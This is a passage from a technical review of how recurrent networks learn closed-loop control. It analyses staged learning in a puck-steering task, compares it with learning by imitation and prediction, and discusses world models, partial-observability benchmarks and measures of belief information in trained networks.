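Gradient descent also moves μ in the wrong direction at first, lowering it even though braking needs a positive μ. For a linear controller that starts with σ_zm and μ both at zero, the slope of the 50-step loss with respect to μ has the same sign as the slope with respect to σ_zm and is about 93 percent as large. Because successive positions are nearly equal, making either number negative pulls the drifting puck back. The slope with respect to μ reverses only when the pull is strong enough for growing swings to add substantially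 to the loss.

The rank-one model has a further delay because μ is the product of σ_zu and σ_vm, so changing either factor has little effect while the other is close to zero. The simulated networks need not start with this difficulty. Training adjusts every entry of W, and the counterpart of μ is zᵀWm, which a given change in W affects just as much when W is zero. The rank-one analysis may therefore exaggerate how slowly the recurrent weights change at first.

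### Other causes of staged learning

Many kinds of network learn simple structure before complex structure, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Ger and Barak see their result as an example of it, because a proportional controller is simpler than one that also brakes. This description is accurate, but it doesn't explain why proportional control comes before a brake alone, which also has a single gain. The slope of the loss and the network's direct access to position explain the order in more detail.

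Staged learning can also occur without feedback, recurrence or a hidden variable. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses an agent that learns to intercept a moving target. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a description of the target's motion and commits to a whole sequence of movements. It is penalised for effort and for missing the target at the end.

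In the simplest version, with an effort cost of weight a and an endpoint cost of weight g, the learning equations are linear. The error in the agent's final location shrinks at a rate proportional to a + g, and every other error in its movements shrinks at a rate proportional to a. If g is much larger than a, the agent learns to reach the target long before it learns to do so efficiently. Vastola and Rajan call this difference a gap in the spectrum of the matrix that governs learning. They found the same order in versions with discounting and with a cost for being far from the target during the episode.

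Vastola and Rajan's model gives a rival explanation for staged learning in general, but it cannot produce the puck network's whole loss curve. Each error in the model decays exponentially at a fixed rate. On a logarithmic plot, a sum of such terms can flatten as the fast ones disappear, but it can never steepen again. The second drop, in Stage 3, therefore requires rates that change during training. The puck network's rates change because its feedback makes the effect of larger output weights depend on how well it already brakes. Vastola and Rajan name this kind of feedback as a major obstacle to extending their results to closed-loop control.

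A plateau can also occur without competing horizons. In *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs*, a 2026 follow-up, Ger and Barak constructed two linear rank-one networks with the same four overlaps, and therefore the same outputs, and trained both in an open loop to imitate a simple filter. Only one went through a pronounced plateau. The networks differed only in quantities that had no effect on their initial behaviour, such as the length of **u** and its overlap with **m**. The puck experiment does not vary these quantities separately, so some of its plateau could depend on the starting weights.

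Another possibility is that learning speeds up because the network passes a bifurcation, a critical point at which its dynamics change abruptly. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, 2026) studies large random networks whose activity is chaotic before training. Each network feeds its output back to its units, and a slow learning rule adjusts only the output weights until the output reaches a constant target. As the output grows, the feedback becomes strong enough to suppress the chaos. At one recurrent strength, this happened when the output reached 0.2 in normalized units. In Vaidya's theory, the learning rate affects when the network reaches this critical output but not the critical value itself.

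The puck system also passes through a bifurcation when its dominant pair of eigenvalues crosses the unit circle. But a 50-step loss changes smoothly at that point, since eigenvalues of size 1.001 and 0.999 produce almost the same short episode. The crossing matters for learning because on one side of it larger output weights eventually make the motion diverge, while on the other they damp it. This explains why the loss falls rapidly, though still smoothly, around the time of the crossing. Unlike Vaidya's networks, the puck network starts with weak recurrence, so it has no chaotic activity to suppress.

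### The evidence for a representation of velocity

Ger and Barak title their account of Stage 2 "Building a world model". They infer the velocity representation from the effective gains and the stability of the loop. They do not report probing the network state or altering an encoded velocity. A probe could probably have recovered velocity even before training, so decoding it would not have been enough to show when the representation formed. Altering the network state would have shown which part of it carries the velocity signal to the output.

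The dominant pair's entry into the unit circle, together with a positive effective k2, is still good evidence that the network has begun to brake in response to motion. The trained network has fixed weights and behaves almost linearly near the mark, and a controller of this kind cannot bring the puck to rest unless its push depends on earlier positions.

The evidence that the network estimates velocity accurately is weaker. During Stage 2 the third eigenvalue is small and close to σ_vu, so the network gives little weight to its last push. Its velocity signal must therefore be close to the difference between the last two positions, which is one step out of date. The error is modest while the pushes are gentle. In the example with σ_zm = −0.05 and μ = 0.03, the push is about a seventh as large as the velocity. In Stage 3 the pushes become stronger, and ignoring them would cause larger errors.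 The third eigenvalue would be zero for a controller that computes the exact velocity from two positions. In the trained networks it grows, which suggests that they settle on something else, perhaps an outdated difference or an estimate that corrects itself gradually.

Ger and Barak checked whether the stages depend on the details of the task. In one version, time is almost continuous, with each step lasting 0.1 time units and each network unit's activity following its input with a time constant of 1. The three stages, the zigzag and the path of the effective gains all reappeared. Memoryless control still fails in this version, but the swings grow instead of staying the same size, because the network units lag slightly behind the puck. The unstable first stage therefore doesn't depend on the coarse time steps of the main experiment.

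With added penalties on force, at weights of 0.1 and 1, the final loss was higher and the puck oscillated more on its way to the mark, but the plateaus and the stable final gains remained. These penalties are stronger than they may appear, because the formula as printed averages the state error over the 50 steps but sums the squared pushes. A weight of 0.1 therefore makes a squared push count five times as much as an equal squared position.

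The loss includes squared velocity, so training uses information that the network's input lacks. This probably matters little during the first two stages. In a slow oscillation with a pull of 0.03, squared velocity is about 3 percent of the loss. Without the velocity term, the best gains for a controller that measures both position and velocity would change from 0.618 and 1.618 to 1 and 2, so braking would still be necessary. Ger and Barak's multi-frequency tracking task, which penalises only position errors, also produced staged learning.

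The exact gradient is a more important aid. Backpropagation passes through the puck's equations, so each update accounts for all the later effects of a push. An animal, or a reinforcement learning algorithm without a model of the puck, would have to estimate these effects from noisy trials. The trained network computes its velocity signal from positions alone, but the experiment does not show how quickly or reliably it would learn to do so without the puck's equations in the gradient.

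## Learning by acting compared with learning by imitation or prediction

In closed-loop training, a network develops its velocity signal while its own pushes move the puck. It may need this experience, or it may be able to learn the same computation from another controller's behavior. To compare the two ways of learning, Ger and Barak trained a student network with the same architecture and starting weights in an open loop. The student learned to imitate a trained teacher on white noise (independent random numbers).

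### Imitating a trained controller

While the student learned to imitate, Ger and Barak also measured how well it steered a puck. Its steering improved at first, much like that of the closed-loop network. Around the end of Stage 1, when the closed-loop network entered its plateau, the student's loss on the puck rose to a sharp peak. The loss later fell, although the student's imitation improved only slightly as it did. Over all of training, the imitation loss fell by roughly a factor of ten and the loss on the puck by a factor of about ten thousand.

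The effective gains followed the same pattern. Both networks started with gains near zero and ended in similar regions of the (k1, k2) plane, but their paths separated at the end of Stage 1 and crossed different parts of the plane. The peak also appeared in the version of the experiment with nearly continuous time.

The student trains on random numbers that are not the positions of any object, and its outputs move nothing, so its training data contain no velocity. It learns a rule for weighting recent inputs, and this rule becomes a velocity estimate only when someone connects the network to a puck.

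### Why small imitation errors can destabilize the loop

For a linear network, the imitation loss has a simple form. The output is a weighted sum of past inputs, in which an input received j steps earlier has the weight f_j = zᵀWʲm. If the teacher's weights are f*_j and the noise has variance s², the expected imitation loss over an episode of T steps is

s² · Σ (1 − j/T)·(f_j − f*_j)²

The error in each weight adds to the imitation loss separately, and an error of +0.1 adds as much as an error of −0.1. Stability, however, depends on how the weights combine. The table compares several students with their teacher, network B, the hand-built controller with weights of −0.6 on the current position and 0.5 on the previous one. The middle column gives each student's imitation loss as a share of the loss of a student that outputs nothing.

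| Student's weights (current, previous position) | Imitation loss remaining | Long-run factor per step with the puck |
|---|---|---|
| −0.03, 0 | 94% | 1.01 |
| −0.6, 0 | 41% | 1.26 |
| −0.6, 0.3 | 7% | 1.07 |
| −0.48, 0.5 | 2% | 1.04 |
| −0.72, 0.5 | 2% | 0.97 |
| −0.6, 0.5 (same as teacher) | 0% | 0.81 |

The students with weights (−0.48, 0.5) and (−0.72, 0.5) imitate the teacher equally well, but only the second brings the puck to rest. The first student's weights add up to +0.02, so it pushes a stationary puck slowly away from the mark.

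White noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, and swings that last 20 steps or more occupy only a tenth of the frequency range. A student can therefore respond wrongly to slow motion and still have a low imitation loss. But a puck under weak control moves slowly, and its stability depends on the response to that motion. As the student's errors build up, the puck also reaches positions unlike any in the student's training data.

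The first two rows suggest how the peak arises. A weak pull toward the mark steers better than no push at all, so both kinds of training improve the steering at first. In closed-loop training, the growing swings then keep the pull weak until the network has learned to brake. The imitation loss doesn't penalize these swings. Strengthening the pull from 0.03 to 0.6 cuts that loss by more than half, even though the swings then grow by a factor of about 127,000 over 50 steps, up from about 2.

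A real student learns both weights at once, so the loop's stability depends on how far the pull (the weight on the current position) gets ahead of the brake (the weight on the previous position). At the start of training, when z and m have length 1 and W is close to zero, the error in the pull shrinks about twice as fast as the error in the brake, because changes in both z and m reduce the first error, whereas only changes in W reduce the second. If these rates persisted with network B as the teacher, the loop would remain unstable until the imitation loss had fallen to about a tenth of its initial value. Until then, the swings would grow by at most 2 percent per step, too little to cause a sharp peak. The pull must therefore get further ahead to produce the peak that Ger and Barak observed. This could happen with a different teacher or if the lengths of z and m changed.

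Ger and Barak propose that the student's output weights grow unchecked because the imitation loss has no long-horizon component. They present this as a possible explanation and do not report a run in which they limited the output weights.

### Separating the inputs from the feedback

In the puck comparison, the student has a different loss, receives different inputs and cannot influence them. Any of these three differences could contribute to the peak.

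Ger and Barak's second task, in which a network moves a cursor to follow a moving target, partly separates the effect of feedback from the effect of realistic inputs. Students trained to imitate a teacher on white-noise input became unstable or ineffective controllers. Imitation converged only when the teacher moved the cursor and the student received the resulting cursor and target positions. The student's outputs still did not affect its inputs, so more realistic inputs were enough to make imitation work without feedback from the student's own actions.

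Even with these inputs, the student's loss on the actual task peaked before it fell. Both networks in this task learned with Adam, so the peak does not depend on the clipped, fixed-rate gradient descent of the puck experiment. To match the teacher, the student also had to learn its input weights, while the closed-loop network could keep random ones.

The corresponding experiment for the puck would train a student on episodes that the teacher steers, but a good teacher produces uninformative episodes. An unstable memoryless controller can match every push the best controller makes after the second, so only the first two pushes of each episode would distinguish such a student from its teacher. This problem should be less severe in the cursor task, because the moving target keeps producing new combinations of position and velocity.

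Ger and Barak also started open-loop training from several points along the closed-loop network's Stage 3 path, where the loop was already stable. The effective gains again left the closed-loop path, which they take as a sign that feedback shapes learning even after the loop is stable. This is weak evidence for their account of competing horizons, because two different losses usually have different gradients and would lead to different paths anyway. They do not report that these runs became unstable.

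### Theories of open-loop learning

When the network is linear and its inputs are white noise, imitation amounts to fitting a linear filter, and equations can describe the learning process. *Dynamically Learning to Integrate in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) analyzes networks that start with small recurrent weights and learn to add up their inputs. As these networks learn, an outlying eigenvalue leaves the cluster around zero, called the bulk, and moves toward the value the task requires. A small set of equations that tracks this outlier describes the learning.

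In continuous time, each unit's activity decays at rate 1 unless the recurrent weights sustain it. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 cancels the decay, so the network can hold a sum indefinitely. For a damped oscillation, the target is the complex pair

λ = 1 − c ± iω

where c sets how quickly the oscillation fades and ω sets its frequency. Ger and Barak reproduced this case with a teacher and several students. A pair of outliers left the bulk and converged to the teacher's values, while most of the other eigenvalues hardly changed. Students with stronger initial recurrent weights converged faster.

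These are eigenvalues of W alone. They are the right quantities to follow in open-loop training because the loss measures only the filter. But a student's W can approach the teacher's while the student's closed loop with the puck remains unstable.

Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, allow the importance of an input to vary with its position in the sequence. Their main derivation concerns a network that gives one output at the end of a sequence of T inputs. It makes three assumptions:

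1. The inputs are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance.
2. The directions that relate inputs to outputs stay the same over time, and only the strengths of the relations change.
3. The network's weights line up with these directions from the start.

The network then splits into independent modes. Each mode has an input weight a, a recurrent weight b and an output weight c, and gradient descent with small steps minimizes a quantity proportional to

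Σ (s_i − c·b^(T−i)·a)²

for each mode, where s_i is the strength of the relation between input i and the final output. If b starts below 1, the factor b^(T−i) shrinks the contribution of early inputs to the gradient. The network therefore learns relations faster if they are stronger or involve later inputs.

For the puck, this implies that an imitating student should learn its response to the current position before its response to earlier ones, so position comes before velocity in both kinds of training. Feedback explains why the closed-loop network's first response stays weak, but it isn't needed to explain why position comes first.

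Proca and colleagues' formula cannot describe the whole solution, however. With one input and one output, an aligned network has only one active mode, and its push is

u(t) = b·u(t−1) + c·a·y(t)

The Jury test shows that no values of a, b and c let this controller bring the puck to rest. One of the test's inequalities requires c·a to be negative, so that the controller pulls the puck toward the mark, but then no value of b satisfies another inequality. Estimating velocity requires weights on the current and previous positions that have opposite signs and separately adjustable strengths. With a single mode, the second weight depends on the first, and the controller also responds to earlier positions.

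Proca and colleagues also find that when one mode cannot fit both a recent relation and an older one, the network's use of memory changes abruptly with their relative importance. If the last input matters much more, the recurrent weight falls to nearly zero and the network ignores the older relation. Once the older relation's relative importance passes a threshold, the network starts to use its memory. This suggests that a student could drop a weak memory response entirely, because the imitation loss does not measure whether stability depends on that response.

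Proca and colleagues also find that a task in which earlier inputs matter more than later ones requires a recurrent weight above 1. Such tasks become harder, and perhaps impossible, to learn as the sequences get longer. The best linear puck controller gives earlier inputs far more weight than later ones. Because its recurrent eigenvalue is −1.618, it would respond to a random input received 49 steps earlier with a push about 56 billion times as large as that input. In a network with hyperbolic-tangent units, saturation would keep the outputs finite, but it might then be hard to tell from them how the network responds to small displacements, which can make the controller one of the worst teachers for a student trained on its responses to white noise.

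### Predicting the next observation

Encoding velocity is more directly useful to a network that predicts its next observation. The puck's next position is its current position plus its current velocity, so any error in the velocity estimate appears in full in the prediction. If the network doesn't steer, its errors also can't destabilize a feedback loop. Like the exact velocity formula, the predictor needs the last push as well as the last two positions.

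A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined three world models on simple simulated tasks, including one in which a moving cart must swing up a pole and balance it. Each model encodes images as a vector, called a latent, and predicts later latents from the actions.

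Of the three systems, only DreamerV3 is recurrent. It receives one image at a time and carries context forward in its network state. TD-MPC2 and LeWM get their context from the frames they encode, either one frame or three together. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained versions with different numbers of frames, and versions that also received the true velocities while encoding images.

They then used nonlinear probes to decode the velocities from the latents. The table gives each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets, so a value of 100 or more means the latents did not help decode velocity. The last column gives the R² of latents predicted ten steps ahead, also as a percentage.

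| System and input | Velocity error | Ten-step prediction |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, one frame | 131 | 28 |
| TD-MPC2, three frames | 11 | 30 |
| TD-MPC2, one frame and true velocity | 1.8 | 80 |
| LeWM, one frame | 130 | 79 |
| LeWM, three frames | 10 | 97 |
| LeWM, one frame and true velocity | 1.3 | 99 |
| DreamerV3, images one at a time | 9.5 | 64 |
| DreamerV3, images and true velocity | 8.1 | 38 |

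DreamerV3's result shows that a recurrent state can replace several frames. The comparison does not include an untrained recurrent network, so it does not show that training created the velocity information. The three-frame LeWM result also calls for caution, because the probe that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe for LeWM trained on images reads three consecutive latents and could itself compute velocity by comparing the encoded positions.

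Better velocity encoding did not consistently raise the reward. TD-MPC2's reward changed little when it received the true velocities, and DreamerV3's fell. LeWM's rose from 171 to 195 with one frame and from 151 to 178 with three, far below the 757 it reached when it received positions and velocities instead of images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole requires planning further ahead than the 30 steps over which they measured predictions. They suggest that adding velocity to DreamerV3 may have created a mismatch, because the part of the model that interprets new images received it but the part that predicts without images did not.

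They also ran a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model. When they added noise to the simulator's predicted steps but kept the encoding of the state exact, the probes still scored perfectly, but the reward fell. A system can therefore represent velocity accurately and still act badly because it uses that velocity to make poor predictions.

LeWM learned only from recordings, half from episodes of random actions and half from episodes run by a trained TD-MPC2 controller. It learned without reward, and a separate planner chose the actions afterwards. Its predictions became accurate even though it never experienced the effects of its own choices, but it earned poor reward, so accurate short predictions were not enough for control.

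### Building velocity in

Some methods build an explicit velocity variable into the model instead of relying on training to discover one. In *History-informed Lagrangian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) use a recurrent network to encode eight past positions of a pendulum, and a separate part of the model converts this encoding into a velocity. The model then predicts later positions and velocities using equations of motion with learned mass, potential energy and damping.

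Their loss includes the true velocities, both at the start of each prediction and during the following steps. When they removed the term for the starting velocity, the mean squared error of that velocity rose from 0.115 to 0.245, while the error of the predicted motion hardly changed (0.118 to 0.117). The rest of the model apparently compensated for the less accurate velocity. Good predictions therefore do not guarantee an accurate velocity, even when a designer labels one output as velocity.

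In *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models*, Demirkaya, Stratis and colleagues (2026) write down the known equations and use a neural network only for the unknown ones. A classical smoother, rather than a learned recurrent encoder, fills in the unmeasured variables by estimating each state from measurements before and after it. The neural network then trains on these estimates as if they were true, and the two steps alternate. In both methods the designer decides in advance which hidden variables exist, so their success is not evidence that a network would discover velocity on its own.

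### Whether feedback changes the solution or only the path

In Ger and Barak's comparison, networks trained by acting and networks trained by imitation passed through different controllers as they learned. The two kinds of training also differed in their loss and inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. It also can't show whether feedback is necessary to reach the final solution, because the student learned to imitate a controller that could already steer the puck.

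When a linear student's imitation loss reaches zero, its weights f_j match the teacher's for all 50 steps of the episode. The student then steers exactly as the teacher does over any episode of that length, so their effective gains must agree. The two networks may still differ in their recurrent weights and in how they encode velocity.

A more informative experiment would use no teacher. One network would learn to predict the puck's position under random pushes, with the pushes as a second input. The researcher would then freeze its input and recurrent weights and train only its output weights while it steered the puck. If it steered as well as a network trained in a closed loop from the start, experience of its own actions would be needed only to set the gains, not to form the memory. The comparison would also need a network with random recurrent weights, since such a network has a faint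 memory of past positions, and large output weights might extract the velocity from it.

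## Evidence from other tasks and other hidden variables

The hidden variable partly determines whether training has to shape a network's memory or only the weights that read from it. Velocity is an easy case because two position readings are enough to determine it. Other experiments hide different quantities, and many train the network without using the equations of the object it controls.

### Swinging up a pendulum without velocity readings

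In 2015, Heess and colleagues trained agents to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. The agents received only the pendulum's angle. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so an agent had to build up energy by pushing in the direction of motion and then brake near the top, both of which depend on velocity.

Each agent had two recurrent networks, an actor that chose the push and a critic that learned to estimate how much reward would follow a given push after a given history. Gradient descent changed the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. No gradient passed through the pendulum's equations, so training did not have the help of Ger and Barak's exact gradient. The agents still learned to bring the pendulum upright.

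In a harder task, the agent had to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart. It received the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their velocities or the pole's length, which changed between episodes. A recurrent agent with LSTM units, whose gates control what the network stores and for how long, solved the task reliably. An agent with plain recurrent units did much worse, presumably because gradients did not propagate well through the 350-step episodes. A feedforward agent, which has no memory, failed entirely.

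Pole length stays constant within an episode and shows only in the pole's response to pushes. The puck's equivalent would be an unknown mass M. A push u would then change the velocity by u/M, and three positions and a push would determine the mass:

position(t+2) − 2·position(t+1) + position(t) = u(t)/M

The exact velocity is y(t) − y(t−1) + u(t−1)/M. To compute it, a network would have to store an estimate of 1/M and multiply its last push, u(t−1), by that estimate, which a linear network with fixed weights cannot do.

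Heess and colleagues also gave a feedforward agent the velocities. It solved the variable-length task only partly and less reliably than the recurrent agent, which they say was because it could not identify the pole's length. They mention this result without showing the data.

The memoryless agent failed with the same inputs, which is good evidence that the recurrent agents used past observations. But we can't tell much from their reward about how they stored this information. An agent could swing the pole up equally well whether it stored the last angle, the velocity, or some mixture of velocity and pole length that suits the task.

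### Benchmarks that remove the velocities

Researchers now often test an agent's memory on simulated legged robots by removing either the velocities or the positions from its observations. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that an agent needs only a few past steps to recover missing velocities. They also found that scores on these tasks are a poor measure of how well an agent recovers the velocities.

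Over 30 training runs, one study compared recurrent agents that received partial observations with memoryless agents that received the full state. The recurrent agents did better more often than not, including on the Ant and Walker robots when they observed only positions. This suggests that missing information was not the main difficulty. On Walker with only velocities observed, widening the networks also raised the score.

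This finding weakens the explanation for the variable-length pole, because a recurrent agent can outperform a memoryless one that receives velocity even when there is no hidden length to identify. Comparing the two agents on a pole of fixed length would show how much of the advantage came from identifying the length.

The learning algorithm also matters. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) compares an agent that learns from a continuous stream of experience with one that learns from batches. Across four robots, each tested with velocities removed and with positions removed, the streaming agent matched the batch agent in one of the eight cases, beat it in another, trailed it by varying margins in five, and failed to learn in the last, Walker2d without velocities. Both agents used the same type of recurrent unit, so this failure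 does not show that the unit cannot hold the velocity.

Hidden positions can be harder to recover than hidden velocities, because an agent that estimates position by adding up velocity readings also accumulates their errors, unless something else reveals the position. The agent in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) represents its belief explicitly as a collection of possible states and uses a learned model to plan. On the HalfCheetah robot, it performed well without velocities but struggled without positions. The paper suggests that model errors matter more when the missing coordinates are crucial for short-term prediction. This could explain the result even if errors in the velocity readings did not accumulate.

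The most direct way to test whether training has to shape the memory is to freeze the recurrent weights at their random starting values. Wang, He and Jin (2026) did this in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* and trained only a multilayer network that chose actions from the memory. In one type of agent, this left about 597,000 of 1.39 million parameters to train. Agents with frozen recurrent weights matched fully trained ones on a wide range of tasks, including continuous control and recalling information over hundreds of steps, with modest losses in a few cases. Wang and colleagues also cite work by other researchers in which agents with frozen networks failed on tasks that required counting.

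A calculation for the puck shows how a frozen memory can be enough. If W keeps its weak random starting values, the previous position reaches the units along the vector Wm, whose length is about 0.1. An output vector about five times as long as the starting one can then give the current position a weight of −0.6 and the previous position a weight of 0.5. These weights reproduce network B, the stable controller that uses the outdated velocity.

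Gradient descent can reach the same result much faster when it can change W. At the start of training, a given slope of the loss changes the weight on the previous position about a hundred times faster through W than through the output weights. The recurrent weights in Ger and Barak's experiment may therefore have grown because changing them was the easiest way, though not the only way, to produce a velocity signal.

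### Following a target with four frequencies

Ger and Barak used a cursor task as a second test. The target's horizontal motion is the sum of two sinusoids, at 0.1 and 0.3 Hz, and its vertical motion is the sum of two more, at 0.2 and 0.4 Hz. All four have the same amplitude, and their phases are random in each 30-second episode. The linear network receives the positions of the cursor and the target ten times a second and outputs an acceleration along each axis. The loss includes only the squared distance between cursor and target.

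On each axis, the cursor and the target's two sinusoids together have six state variables, and the network receives two combinations of them. Ger and Barak list frequency among the hidden variables, but the frequencies are the same in every episode, so the network can learn them once and store them in its weights. The phases change from episode to episode, so to anticipate the target, the network has to infer them during the episode and keep track of them in its state.

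The loss fell in steps separated by plateaus. When Ger and Barak tested the network on one frequency at a time, they found that each drop occurred as the network began to track the next higher frequency accurately. The eigenvalues of W also changed as the network learned each frequency.

Each sinusoid adds the same amount to the loss when the cursor stays still, so differences in initial loss don't explain why low frequencies come first. But following the 0.4 Hz component requires accelerations 16 times as large as following the 0.1 Hz component, and the same delay produces a larger error. A cursor that copied the target perfectly but 0.2 seconds late would have 1.6 percent of a still cursor's squared error at 0.1 Hz and 25 percent at 0.4 Hz.

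Even a controller designed without information about the frequencies would reduce its error on the slow ones first as its gains increased. If it applies a force equal to k times the position error plus 2√k times the velocity error, the fraction of the squared error that remains in continuous time is (ω²/(ω² + k))², where ω is 2π times the frequency in hertz.

| Gain k | 0.1 Hz | 0.2 Hz | 0.3 Hz | 0.4 Hz |
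|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 37% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 15% |

The order in which the network learns the components is therefore weak evidence that it builds a separate representation for each frequency. The distinct steps and the accompanying changes in W are better evidence, because a gradual rise in these two gains would improve all four components smoothly.

During the first plateau, the network temporarily lost some control over the 0.1 Hz component while learning to control the 0.2 Hz one. Ger and Barak interpret this as a trade-off between keeping control of a learned frequency and changing W to learn a new one. The task does not require this trade-off, because the two components lie on different axes and the cursor's horizontal and vertical motions do not affect each other. The trade-off must come from the weights that the two axes share during learning, and a network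 with separate units for each axis might avoid it.

A student that imitated a trained network improved more evenly across the four frequencies after its initial peak in loss. Feedback may contribute to this, but so may the different loss function. The imitation loss is calculated from differences in pushes, and the pushes needed for the 0.4 Hz component have 256 times the mean square of those for the 0.1 Hz component. The same percentage error therefore adds 256 times as much to the loss at the highest frequency as at 0.1 Hz, which should counteract the tendency to learn low frequencies first.

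Ger and Barak also compared the network with people who had learned to track a similar target with a mirror-reversed cursor. Both took longer to acquire higher frequencies, and the curves of acquisition time against frequency had similar shapes. For the people, acquisition time was the first practice block, out of 20, in which the group's average response in the correct direction exceeded 0.3. For the network, it was an epoch marked on the loss curve. Ger and Barak divided each time by the total length of practice or training.

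The match is loose because the two measures of acquisition differ, dividing by the total rules out comparing absolute speed, and only four frequencies remain. The people already knew how to control a hand and had to adjust to the reversal, whereas the network started from random weights and faced no reversal. Any learner for which fast movements are harder, including the simple controller in the table, would produce a similar trend.

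The tracking task tests the staged account with more hidden variables but the same kind of object. Along each axis, the cursor is a frictionless mass that the network accelerates.

### Measuring information about the belief

Lambrechts and colleagues asked whether training increases the information that a network's state carries about the belief, the probability distribution over the environment's current state given the past. They trained networks by recurrent Q-learning, in which the network estimates the total reward that will follow each available action, counting rewards slightly less for each step of delay. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores. They tested five types of recurrent unit, with four training runs for each.

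In a T-maze, the first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down at the end of a corridor. The agent must then walk 50 steps in one version, or 100 in another, and turn the correct way at the junction. In a third version, each move has a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction. In Mountain Hike, the agent walks across a map toward a summit and receives only noisy readings of its altitude. In a variant, the agent also starts in a random orientation that it cannot observe.

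Lambrechts and colleagues could compute the exact belief for the mazes with Bayes' rule, but for the mountains they approximated it with a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of possible states.

They then estimated the mutual information between the network state h and the belief b with a second neural network, T. This network receives a pair (h, b) and outputs a number. Half of its training pairs come from the same moment, and half combine an h with a randomly chosen b. Training raises the quantity

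average of T over matched pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

which, with enough data, is a lower bound on the mutual information. If T cannot distinguish matched from shuffled pairs, the best value is zero. The better it can distinguish them, the higher the bound rises.

The mazes allow a check on the estimate. With a 50-step corridor, the agent can be in 102 states before the episode ends (51 positions in each of two layouts). An optimal agent visits them equally often, and the information cannot exceed log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. Estimates for the best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and in the longer maze about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits. The estimated bound is therefore close to the true value for well-trained networks in the mazes.

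Return, the total discounted reward, rose with the estimated information in all five tasks. The correlations below pool all types of recurrent unit.

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

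For individual unit types, the linear correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.93. In both mazes without random moves, every network that reached the maximal return had at least about 5 bits of information. With random moves, the best policies had at least 4.5 bits.

The threshold of 5 bits is far above what the maze requires for good behavior. An agent can walk right until it observes the junction and then turn according to the first observation, so it needs to remember only one bit, the layout. Together, that bit and the current observation carry about 1.3 bits about the belief. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the layout would carry 5.67 bits and still turn the wrong way half the time.

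Q-learning explains why the successful networks carried more information. In the 50-step maze, the value of acting optimally rises from about 1.5 at the entrance to 4 at the junction because the reward gets closer. A network that estimates this value accurately must track its position, even though its choice of action does not depend on position. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating the value of actions usually requires more information than choosing them. The threshold therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

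The correlations could have other causes. Each data point comes from one network at one moment in training. Return and information both tend to rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The policy also affects how much information there is to measure. An agent that wanders near the entrance visits few states, which limits the information its network can carry about them.

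Lambrechts and colleagues addressed this second problem by measuring information on histories from noisier policies, including one that acted entirely at random. The random policy doesn't change during training, so the network is tested on the same mix of situations at every checkpoint. The information still rose in GRU networks, a common type of gated recurrent network and the only type tested, so the rise reflects a change in the network.

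Part of the measured increase in information during training could come from existing information becoming easier to decode, rather than from the network acquiring new information. An untrained network carries faint traces of past inputs, which an estimator with 10,000 samples may fail to detect. The check against the ceiling applies to trained networks, so it doesn't show that the bound is tight early in training. Easier decoding would still matter, because the network also has to decode this information to produce its output.

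A researcher would have to change the amount of belief information directly to find out whether it improves control. Lambrechts and colleagues propose adding a loss term that rewards high mutual information and checking whether the return improves.

### Discarding what the task does not need

A belief covers every part of the state, including parts that don't affect reward. Lambrechts and colleagues tested how networks handle such parts by adding one or four variables that drifted at random and affected nothing else. The network received a noisy reading of each variable at every step.

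During training, information about the relevant part of the belief increased, and information about the irrelevant part generally decreased. In the 50-step maze, both trends continued long after the GRU networks had reached the optimal policy. A network can therefore keep reorganizing its memory after its behavior has stopped improving, and measuring return alone would not reveal this.

With four irrelevant variables added to the maze, the GRU networks still carried more information about those variables than about the agent's position and the layout, because there is more to encode in four drifting variables. The network also receives readings of these variables at every step, so it would have to cancel its own inputs to remove the information completely.

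One type of unit, the bistable recurrent cell (BRC), was an exception. In the maze, its information about the irrelevant variables did not fall, even when there was only one irrelevant variable. With four, its information about the relevant variables did not rise, and it failed to reach a near-optimal return. It did well in the maze without irrelevant variables, so it seems to have trouble filtering the input rather than remembering the cue.

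Selective forgetting is stronger evidence than the correlations with return because the same network gained one kind of information while losing the other. A general growth in memory would have increased information about everything the network receives.

### Networks trained to predict reward

A network can also become sensitive to a hidden state without controlling anything. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) modeled experiments in which mice smelled an odor and received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version the drink always came, but in the other it was omitted on 10 percent of trials, so a mouse that was still waiting could not be sure whether a reward was coming. The hidden state was one of 25 possible states, each defined by the phase of the trial and the time spent in it.

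The networks had 50 GRU units and learned only to predict future reward. After training, a linear readout of the network state explained 61 percent of the variance of the beliefs in the first version and 67 percent in the second. In untrained networks, it explained 38 and 41 percent.

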